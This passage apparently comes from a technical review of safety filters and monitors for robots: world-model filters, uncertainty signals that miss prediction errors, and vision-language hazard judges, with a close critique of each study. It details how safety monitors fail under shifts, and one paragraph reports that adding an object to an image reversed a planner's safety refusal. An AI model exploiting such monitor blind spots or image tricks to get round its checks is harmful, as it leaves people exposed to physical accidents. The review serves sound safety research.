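UNISafe halved the failures and raised the success rate, though it took control on more than a third of steps. The failure rate of the variant in the last row was two points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. That variant left 28% of attempts incomplete and completed fewer than the robot did without a filter.

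The variant's score was the variance of the networks' average predictions. Seo and colleagues say this score mixes randomness with lack of knowledge. Sliding blocks are hard to predict exactly, even after thousands of examples. A filter that treats this randomness as a sign of an unfamiliar situation will probably keep pulling the arm away from the contact it needs to do the task.

The results also depended on the policy. With a policy trained by imitation, the failure rate rose from 44% without a filter to 51% with the plain filter. UNISafe reduced it to 15% but left 28% of attempts incomplete.

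A harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. With the original policy, the plain filter reduced failures only from 52% to 49%, while UNISafe reduced them to 22%. Seo and colleagues do not say whether the world model had trained on the varied blocks, so it is unclear whether a shift from training made the plain filter less useful. Without a filter, the world model's prediction error was lower on the varied blocks, which would be odd if they were unfamiliar. The harder task may instead require more precise predictions.

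They also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data contained 720 attempts, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a more cautious threshold.

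Every replay was of a failure, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would block a good move. The tower also had the same layout as in training. Seo and colleagues write that the model cannot reliably filter entirely different towers, though it can recognise them as unfamiliar. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions, which can't be guaranteed in a home. They acknowledge that a familiar prediction may still be wrong.

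### When the same action can end differently

A plain filter can miss a hazard even when the training recordings cover it well. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a world model on a simulated robot arm that tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between attempts, and the robot could not measure them.

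The plain filter averages the safety value over the possible next states. If a tilt has a value of 0.5 on a rough block and −0.3 on a slippery one, and both are equally likely, the average is 0.1, so the filter allows the tilt. In the tests, 54% of attempts failed both with the plain filter and without any filter. When Seo and Bajcsy fixed the physics and retrained everything, the plain filter reduced failures from 56% to 39%.

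Their alternative, LUCID, uses the worst plausible next state instead of the average. One network searches for the prediction with the lowest safety value, while the fallback policy learns to handle it. To keep the search realistic, the altered prediction must stay close to the world model's own, and the resulting state must resemble recorded ones. With varied physics, LUCID reduced failures to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. Without the second requirement, the search produced predictions of blocks falling in physically impossible ways, and the robot never completed the task.

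LUCID improved task completion less in another test. Seo and Bajcsy took 100 successful runs by a human operator and replayed each under 20 different physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 runs avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 with the plain filter and 10 with no filter. Across all replays, failures fell from 47% with no filter to 11% with LUCID, but successes rose only from 33% to 34%, so nearly all the prevented failures became attempts that ran out of time.

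A real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The spatula was either left bare or covered with one of two kinds of tape to change the friction. The plain filter prevented failures only on some surfaces, while LUCID had lower failure rates on all three.

### Hazards that the sensors do not show

The choice of sensor can determine whether a filter remains reliable when moved from simulation to hardware. In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained filters for a walking humanoid in a simulated copy of a real laboratory, with blue bins as obstacles. Before any fine-tuning on real data, the robot collided in 27% of simulated trials and 80% of real ones when it used a camera-based filter with a world model. With a filter that also used LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, it collided in 19% of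 simulated trials and 20% of real ones.

These rates are not directly comparable, because the hardware test used only ten set-ups, all with a bin in the robot's way. Without a filter, the robot collided in every one of them, compared with 49% of simulated trials. Relative to no filter, the camera-based filter reduced collisions by about 45% in simulation and 20% on hardware, so it still lost more than half its benefit. The filter with LiDAR reduced them by about 61% in simulation and 80% on hardware. LiDAR probably transferred better because a distance reading depends less on how the simulator draws a bin.

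Sometimes a robot's sensors do not measure the dangerous quantity at all. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep it from exceeding 72°C. The paper uses the term "estimation gap" for cases where the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating a safety limit. A filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

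On average, the camera-only filter took over at a lower temperature than the filter with infrared, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had not learned that lifting the pan makes it safer. In one example, it predicted overheating even as the arm lifted the pan away.

To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the image and $H$ the entropy, this share is

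$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

The measure is 0 for an image that contains no information about safety and 1 for an image that fully determines whether the situation is safe. A simple classifier on the encoder's output gave estimates of 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for infrared. With the ordinary camera, the same classifier was right 87% of the time, mostly because safe moments were common. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.63.

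The robot does not necessarily need an infrared camera once deployed. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the ordinary images contained little information about temperature, so the filter intervened earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

A prediction gap occurs when a robot can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot foresee it. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Using only camera images, the world model estimated less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. When the gripper also had a touch sensor, the model made this mistake in only one of 50 trials.

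They then calibrated both filters to let through about 12% of spills, and each let through 14%. This required the camera-only filter to intervene whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. Calibration had made the camera-only filter as safe as the other one, but it now blocked most harmless pours. When the bottle was empty, it allowed the movement in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

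### Measuring needless refusals

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter has to block because of its latent states. If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. With camera images, two recorded states are almost never identical, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

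Suppose one cell holds 50 safe cases and no hazards, another holds 30 safe cases and one hazard, and a third holds 20 safe cases and ten hazards. The overlap is 50%, because half of the 100 safe cases share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the last two cells to avoid every hazard, so it also refuses those 50 safe cases. The paper uses the same reasoning to prove that the overlap is the minimum share of safe cases such a filter must refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard.

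One study compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block appears in a random place. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. All three filters were used with the same planner and calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards.

| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
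|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the other designs. With it, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter, and the share of attempts that ended in a wall collision fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters reduced that share further, to at most 1%, but they often stopped the ball permanently.

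To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the finished world model could not distinguish the scenes in any pair. The encoder received images that showed the block, but the latent state contained almost no information about it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs distinguished to 10%, and the separate encoder reached 86%.

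This also explains how a filter can meet its 2% target and still accept 15% of the hazards that the block causes. Most hazards in the recordings involved walls, and the filter accepted few of those. If blocks caused half the hazards in a new maze, and the filter still accepted 15% of the block hazards, it would miss at least 7.5% of all hazards.

The overlap only roughly predicts how a trained filter will behave. It depends on the size of the cells, and for the separate encoder it ranged from 37% to 54% as Mootz and colleagues changed the number of groups. A trained classifier can also separate cases within a cell, which is why the first design refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. Refusals also depend on how easily the classifier can use its input. When the same small classifier was given the exact positions of the ball and block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with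 the separate encoder.

These results all come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random pushes, but a planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal, so the 2% limit does not strictly apply to the hazards that arise in use. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to planned pushes, and testing on real robots, to future work.

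## Uncertainty signals that stay low while the predictions are wrong

A filter with a faulty world model can still prevent accidents if it becomes more cautious whenever the model is wrong, which requires a signal that rises with the model's errors. UNISafe uses the disagreement between several networks that predict the same next state. Of two more recent filters, one checks whether the learned safety value is consistent from one step to the next, and the other measures the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one the robot then observed.

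### Three signals

A filter can compute the disagreement between networks' predictions before the robot acts, though this requires extra networks. Disagreement reflects a lack of training examples, but the networks all learn from the same recordings. If those recordings are misleading about present conditions, the networks can all make the same mistake, and disagreement stays low.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes ACoFi, which checks whether successive estimates of the safety value agree. Before each action, a network estimates the action's safety value, $Q$. When the next image arrives, the filter recalculates that value from the state the robot has reached, giving a second estimate, $R$. The score is $\max(Q-R,\,0)$, so it counts only estimates that were too optimistic. If $Q$ was 0.6 and $R$ is 0.4,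 the score is 0.2. When such errors become frequent, an adaptive conformal update makes the filter hand control to the fallback policy sooner. ACoFi needs no extra networks, but it can't score an estimate until one step after making it.

It guarantees that, in the long run, at most a chosen share of the task policy's actions lead to a state whose learned safety value is below the limit. If the value function gives a high score to a car that is about to crash, the guarantee can hold right up to the crash.

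For the main test, Huriot and colleagues trained a filter on a simulated car with constant speed, then varied the speed at random between zero and twice the original. Out of about 600 steps per run, the car spent an average of 3.8 below the safety limit with a fixed threshold and 2.0 with ACoFi. With random steering errors instead, the averages were 4.8 with the fixed threshold and 1.7 with ACoFi. But these counts have the same problem, because they use the learned value and so would not include a collision that the value function failed to recognise. The random speeds also averaged out to the training speed, whereas a slippery floor could make every movement longer than expected.

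In a second driving task, ACoFi reduced the steps below the limit from 140 to 20 per thousand at its most cautious setting. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without any filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi at that setting, so most of the drop in goals also occurred with the fixed threshold.

The third signal is the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image:

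$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert_2.$$

This signal also arrives one step late, but it compares the model with an observation. Cao and Bansal built a filter on it and tested all three signals in *When World Models Lie* (September 2026).

### A car on a slippery patch

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 drives at normal speed. In the test, the car moved 1.5 times as fast inside one region, so it travelled further at each step than the model predicted.

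In the reported run, the car entered this region at step 10. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the recalculated safety value was no lower than the original estimate. Both values came from networks trained on the slower car, and both indicated that the car was getting safer. The threshold therefore did not change, and the car hit the obstacle.

The car also crashed with UNISafe. Disagreement hardly changed when the car sped up, and it stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal then mapped disagreement over many positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery region and the rest of the floor.

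The gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and the new filter steered it away in time. This run shows that the other two signals can fail, but not how often, because Cao and Bansal give no crash rates for the car.

### Assuming the worst nearby state

Cao and Bansal's filter does not rely on the safety value of the predicted state alone. It searches a region around that state and uses the lowest value it finds:

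$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2 \,\le\, r_{t+1}} V(z).$$

The radius $r_{t+1}$ depends on the prediction errors so far. In the tests, the target was a radius that would cover 80% of errors, and the adaptive conformal update widened it whenever too many errors fell outside. Cao and Bansal capped the radius at a maximum set from calibration runs, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. The filter starts at this maximum because there are no prediction errors yet.

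Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. The lowest value in the region is then 0.4 if the radius is 0.5, and 0.1 if the radius is 2. A filter that intervenes at 0.15 or below allows the action with the smaller radius and switches to the fallback policy with the larger one, even though the model's prediction is the same.

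### Moving a globe past a vase

Cao and Bansal next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,286 failed. They compared the new filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and a plain latent filter.

Under familiar conditions, where the only errors were the model's ordinary ones, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. In one example, the plain filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter intervened earlier. When Cao and Bansal converted the new filter's worst nearby state back into an image, it showed the vase toppling.

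They then created larger errors by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and by giving the model images up to four steps old. The new filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain filter.

UNISafe had even fewer failures, but many of its attempts ended with neither a success nor an accident. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more often in this task because its images, movements and contacts are more complex. In the car test, disagreement was too low to prevent the crash.

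The new filter also left more attempts incomplete after the changes. Cao and Bansal consider this less serious than a failure, because an arm that stops short of the vase can try again.

### Throwing a tomato into a bin

In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, 480 runs in total. They counted a failed recording as rescued if the filter's interventions prevented the failure.

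In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. ACoFi and the plain filter prevented few of these failures, but UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe probably did well because its networks take the proposed action as an input, and the jerk was unlike the actions in training.

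In the third condition, the images reached the model ten steps late, or two thirds of a second at the robot's 15 steps per second. The best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. Disagreement stayed below its threshold in the example Cao and Bansal show. They think the late images still resembled the model's training images, even though they no longer matched what the arm was doing.

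Each of these comparisons uses 20 failed recordings per filter, so "half as many" could mean a difference of ten rescues or only a few. The successful recordings tested whether the filters would spoil good throws, but Cao and Bansal plot those results without discussing them.

The replays may also have made UNISafe look better than it would in normal use. The recorded actions continued regardless of what the filter did, so the arm could not stall as it had in the simulation.

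### Delay, cost and the theorem

The new filter can widen its region only after a prediction has gone wrong. With the settings used in the tests, each error larger than the radius lowers the working error level by 4 percentage points. If the level is at its 20% target when conditions change, five such errors in a row bring it to zero, and the radius jumps to its maximum. The radius may grow sooner, because the new errors are also used to calculate it. But five steps take a third of a second on the real arm, and a dropped glass falls about half a metre in that time.

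The search also takes computing time. On a high-end graphics card, the new filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. The arm allows 67 milliseconds per step, so the new filter was fast enough, but it might not be on a slower computer or a robot that needs quicker control.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often prediction errors exceed the radius. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which this happens in a run of $T$ steps is at most

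$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is an allowance for errors above the maximum radius, and $\lambda$ is the step size of the adaptive update. For the hardware settings, the bound is $0.45 + 17/T$ and holds with a probability of at least 75%. In a ten-second run of 150 steps ($T = 150$), the error could exceed the radius on 56% of steps without violating the theorem.

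The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The adaptive update alone does not need this assumption, but the maximum radius does. If a new floor or a delayed camera makes most errors larger than that maximum, the region cannot grow enough to cover them. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's own interventions can also break the assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements. They acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

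Some errors may not affect the gap between prediction and observation. In the maze that Mootz and colleagues studied, the latent state contained almost no information about a dangerous block, so comparing latent states would hardly show an error in the block's predicted position. Cao and Bansal's encoder receives the model's prediction along with the new image, so the "observed" state is not fully independent of the prediction.

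A large gap can also be harmless. In one tomato run, the gap spiked when the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced unpredictably. When the gap is large, the filter has to rely on the safety value to determine whether nearby states are dangerous. If the recordings contained no hazards, every state in the region may have a high value, and widening the region will not help the filter detect danger.

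It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping track of errors. The lowest value in a region can't be higher than the value at its centre, so the new filter intervenes in every state where a plain filter with the same threshold would, and possibly in others. A plain filter with a stricter threshold, or a search region of fixed size, might also have prevented many of the failures, but Cao and Bansal report neither comparison.

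### Other evidence on disagreement

Cao and Bansal cite *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that disagreement can stay low while predictions are wrong. Berger and colleagues trained world models like those in Dreamer, a widely used family of learning agents, on four simulated movement tasks. They had each model predict 50 steps ahead, converted the predicted states into body positions, and compared these with what the simulator produced for the same actions.

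The position errors kept growing, but disagreement between five networks did not. It stayed low when runs began from familiar states, and when they began from unfamiliar ones it started high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues think the imagined runs drift towards states that are common in the training data, where the networks agree, even if the real body would have ended up somewhere else. They also found that the models predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

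The drift is the least certain part, and Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for it as qualitative. They chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement was highest there, so some of the later fall in disagreement would be expected by chance. That selection does not explain the results from familiar starting states, where errors grew while disagreement stayed low.

*Biased Dreams* therefore supports the general claim for long imagined runs, but still treats disagreement as a good guide to errors over a single step. The car crashed because of errors that began at the first step on the slippery patch. The drift could matter more during UNISafe's training, which uses longer imagined runs.

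Kwon, Delavari and Nam (2026) report a related case from a driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. A probe detected an obstacle in the model's latent state with an AUROC of 0.85 when the model had just received an image, but only 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. Disagreement between five networks scored 0.51 to 0.52 at distinguishing drives with an obstacle from drives without one, which is about chance. Part of the probe's drop to 0.71 may have occurred because it was trained on observed states rather than imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues trained the model only once, so another run might give different results.

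Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a case closer to the slippery road. They changed the physics of PushT, the simulated block-pushing task, partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. Their world model, DINO-WM, uses a pretrained image encoder with fixed weights. Three networks predicted one step ahead from the last three real images. The table shows the factor by which the change multiplied each quantity.

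| Change | Error in the block's position | Gap between prediction and observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell by about a quarter while the position error almost tripled. An alarm set to flag 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when Khan and Šiljak changed the lighting but not the physics.

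Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the networks making little use of the block's motion. When they replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion, the predictions on the slippery floor were about as accurate as before. In training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, and the friction never changed, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next state. Using the block's motion would have improved those predictions very little, but on a slippery floor it is the main evidence that something has changed. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would probably not help if none of its networks used this evidence.

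This fits most of Cao and Bansal's results. A violent throw is an unusual action, which disagreement can detect. A faster car or a delayed image can change what happens next while each input still looks familiar, which is the concept shift that Sinha and colleagues describe. But Khan and Šiljak tested one task and one world model, with networks that had received about 5% of the original model's training updates. They did not test UNISafe itself or find the drift that Berger and colleagues describe. Disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, although it became much worse at identifying which predictions were wrong.

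Disagreement was more informative in other studies. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error, where 1 means that they rank cases identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. For five networks built on a fixed image encoder, the correlation was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random. It was 0.78 in one other family of world models and 0.42 in another. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking slightly worse in those two families.

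Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models make errors mainly where they have too little data. They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals on 9,000 new sequences from the same tasks. One signal was the variation between repeated predictions that started from different random noise. All three signals rose with the actual prediction error.

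*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model's uncertainty estimates to monitor a two-armed robot handling cables. The monitor's failure detection rate was 3.8% higher than the next-best learned method's.

These results are compatible with the slippery-floor test, because Vakalis and Hansen and Wang measured the signals without changing the physics. Khan and Šiljak expect that training with several levels of friction would fix the failure on the slippery floor, but the next deployment may differ in something else that the recordings held constant. They propose predictors that estimate such properties from recent experience, as some legged robots estimate friction and payload from about half a second of movement. Nobody has yet tested whether these predictors would make disagreement rise when the floor becomes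 slippery.

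## Vision-language models as judges of scenes and plans

A vision-language judge takes the current camera image and a proposed action in words, and classifies the action using what it has learned about objects and accidents in general. It does not have to predict the next image. EMBGuard, a judge that Choi and colleagues built around cases like the plant above the power strip, first classifies the action as risky or not. If the verdict is "risky", it adds one of seven types of risk (fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, contamination or chemicals) and a short description of the hazard. For the plant, the correct outputs are "risky", "electricity" and a description of the power strip directly below the pot.

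The planner needs the type and the description to choose a remedy, so a correct alarm can still lead to a useless remedy if they are wrong. Choi and colleagues gave the outputs of several judges to three planning models at the moment of danger and compared the planners' next actions with remedies chosen by people. The actions matched in 90.4% of cases when the judge had both the type and the hazard right, in 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and in 28.4% when both were wrong.

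We have good reason to expect such a judge to cope with a new home. A failure detector may learn from a few hundred rollouts, whereas a vision-language model is trained on a huge collection of images and text, which probably includes many kitchens and many warnings about water and electricity. The judge also doesn't use the policy's activations, so a policy update can't scramble its input. But few of those images show a robot about to act and have a label for whether the action is safe. Kim and colleagues, who proposed the decision gate, write that these models show weak spatial grounding and poorly calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift. The plant example requires spatial grounding, because the power strip would be harmless if it were on the other side of the room.

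### Generated scenes and real ones

Choi and colleagues trained EMBGuard almost entirely on the output of other models. People wrote example hazards for 24 accident patterns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 expanded them into 2,400 scenarios. The researchers then turned each scenario into a list of objects and spatial relations, so they could add or remove a hazard or change the action while keeping the rest. A Gemini model drew the images. GPT-5.1 checked them with questions such as whether the outlet is beneath the plant pot, and the researchers discarded images that failed. They used the resulting 15,100 image-action pairs, about half of them risky, to fine-tune two small open models, the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3-VL.

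One test set contains 563 held-out pairs from the same process. The other contains 329 real scenes that five of the researchers collected in homes and laboratories. The table shows how often each judge was right. The human figures come from four students who judged samples of 60 generated and 40 real images.

| Judge | Generated scenes | Real scenes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0% | 85.6% | +0.6 |
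| Always answering "risky" | 63.8% | 54.4% | −9.4 |
| Qwen-3-VL-2B, before training | 59.4% | 47.2% | −12.2 |
| EMBGuard-2B | 68.3% | 51.6% | −16.7 |
| Qwen-3-VL-4B, before training | 58.3% | 47.3% | −11.0 |
| EMBGuard-4B | 71.2% | 54.3% | −16.9 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 71.8% | 49.7% | −22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.1% | 55.8% | −13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 58.4% | −3.0 |

EMBGuard-4B scored 16.9 points lower on real scenes than on generated ones, and did no better there than a judge that always answers "risky". Qwen-3-VL-32B, which never trained on the generated set, lost even more, so the move from generated images to real ones does not fully explain the drop. The real set is harder for models in general, though not for people.

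Two differences between the sets probably contribute. GPT-5.1 filtered the generated images, so the ones that remain show hazards that a model can recognise. The real set also has fewer risky cases, 54.4% instead of 63.8%. This difference lowers accuracy by 9.4 points for a judge that always answers "risky", but does not affect a judge that is equally accurate on risky and harmless cases. Choi and colleagues found that general models are strongly biased towards answering "risky". Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave that answer for 83.3% of harmless scenarios. Some of the general models' drop in accuracy may therefore come from the smaller share of risky cases, which makes these models an imperfect control for EMBGuard.

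The untrained versions of EMBGuard's own models are a closer control. Training raised the 4B model's accuracy by 12.9 points on generated scenes and 7.0 on real ones, and the 2B model's by 8.9 and 4.4, so about half of the improvement carried over. EMBGuard-4B therefore lost about six points more than its untrained version in the shift from generated to real scenes. However, the untrained model had less accuracy to lose, since it already did worse on both sets than giving the same answer every time. EMBGuard-4B lost no more than the 32B model, which started at the same level. Training on generated images could plausibly account for anywhere from none to about six points of the 16.9-point drop.

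Accuracy in naming the type of risk gives clearer evidence of a loss. On generated scenes, EMBGuard-4B named the right type in 67.6% of the risky cases it had recognised, compared with 53.5% for the untrained model. On real scenes it lost that advantage, scoring 50.3% to the untrained model's 51.0%. The 32B model hardly changed, scoring 57.2% on generated scenes and 56.9% on real ones. Each judge is scored only on the risky cases it recognised, so the cases differ between judges, but a difference in difficulty alone should have lowered the untrained models' scores too.

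Nearly all the models described hazards much less accurately on real scenes than on generated ones. In recognised cases, EMBGuard-4B's descriptions were correct 50.1% of the time on generated scenes and 14.6% on real ones, while the untrained model's accuracy fell from 48.6% to 10.5%. Because the planners depended heavily on the hazard description, this decline may matter more in a kitchen than the drop in verdict accuracy.

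Choi and colleagues are more hopeful, because models that do well on the generated set tend to do well on the real one. They take this strong correlation as a sign that the generated data captures what matters about real risks. The correlation does suggest that generated scenes can help developers choose between judges. But it is not evidence that a judge keeps its accuracy on real scenes, since the correlation would be the same if every model lost 15 points. Their conclusion has more convincing support in the finding that training on the generated set also improved three models from other families on real scenes. The best of these, based on Google's Gemma-3-4B, reached 57.3%.

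Changing one thing in an otherwise identical scene avoids most of these difficulties. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, found that adding one everyday object to an image reversed a robot planner's safety refusal 5.68% of the time, compared with 0.24% when they repeated the request with the original image. They tested only tasks the planner had already refused, so the result does not show how often an extra object would have made it more cautious.

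### Warnings from recorded robot journeys

EMBGuard evaluates single images, but a moving robot needs a warning before the danger arrives. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on 25 recordings of mobile robots, without training them for the task. For each of 34,912 frames, the models classified the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe from the last 2 to 32 camera images and, in half of the configurations, speed and distance readings.

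The recordings come from three settings. The labels depend mainly on how close the robot was to a person or obstacle, and each setting has its own limits.

| Setting | Frames | Safe | Potentially unsafe | Unsafe | "Unsafe" means closer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN, indoors among people | 16,862 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.6 m, or contact |
| PAL Robotics, indoors | 9,249 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.35 m |
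| CrowdBot, outdoor crowds | 8,801 | 48% | 49% | 3% | 0.5 m |

Comparing plain accuracy between settings would reveal little about the judge, because always answering "safe" would be right in 91% of HuRoN frames and 48% of CrowdBot frames. Farooq and colleagues pool the settings in their main results. Across all frames, always answering "safe" would score 71.6%. Qwen did best with camera images alone, at 71.7% to 73.4% depending on the number of images. InternVL ranged from 48.9% to 66.1% and LLaVA from 61.1% to 66.9%.

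Qwen learned something from the images. With 32 images and the sensor readings, it recognised half of the potentially unsafe frames, which a constant answer would miss. But no configuration of any model recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%).

Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views may make the final moments before a collision hard to classify. The labels may also be partly responsible. The prompt describes "unsafe" as contact, extreme closeness or an unavoidable collision, without giving distances. A person 0.55 metres away counts as unsafe in HuRoN, while an obstacle at that distance counts as only potentially unsafe in the PAL recordings. A model could hardly infer this difference from the images. A deployed judge would have the same difficulty if its new owner used a different threshold for "unsafe".

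The models' confidence was also uneven. Farooq and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If a model is 90% confident about a group of frames but right about only 70% of them, that group has a gap of 20 points. Over all configurations, Qwen had the lowest error, followed by LLaVA and then InternVL. The ranking does not show whether Qwen's confidence is accurate enough to use in a threshold. InternVL's confidence is clearly not accurate enough in some configurations. With 26 or more camera images and no sensor readings, the correlation between its confidence and being right was about −0.5, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Raising the confidence threshold would then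 discard the better predictions first.

For the timing test, Farooq and colleagues treated a classification of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and examined 86 unsafe events. A useful warning had to leave enough time for the robot to react and brake, plus a margin. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs two seconds just to brake. A warning counted as too early if it came more than a set interval before the last useful moment. The table shows results for 5 of the 24 configurations they selected for this test, with the interval set to five seconds, the longest they tried.

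| Judge and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 22% | 57% | 13% | 8% |
| InternVL, 6 images | 21% | 59% | 17% | 2% |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensors | 20% | 59% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensors | 17% | 59% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen, 32 images and sensors | 16% | 49% | 12% | 23% |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, although it almost never recognised an unsafe frame. The event counts leave out warnings that no unsafe event followed, so a judge that warned constantly would cover all 86. InternVL must have given many such warnings. Its accuracy in this configuration was 54.3%, so even if it misclassified every frame that was not safe, it also misclassified 24% of the safe ones. With an interval of one second, no configuration gave useful warnings for more than 9 of the 86 events.

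All of this took place offline, so warnings could not prevent collisions and slow responses were not penalized. There was also no familiar setting to serve as a baseline. The results are evidence of how small general models perform in settings they were not prepared for, but they do not measure how much performance declines from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

### Choosing the right response

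The models in those tests are small, and larger ones do considerably better on a harder kind of question. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models 1,092 cases with one image each and 540 longer cases with two to eight images in order. For a single image, the model had to choose whether the robot should proceed, proceed under stated precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the longer cases, the model could also choose to have the robot recover alone or call a person if something had already gone wrong.

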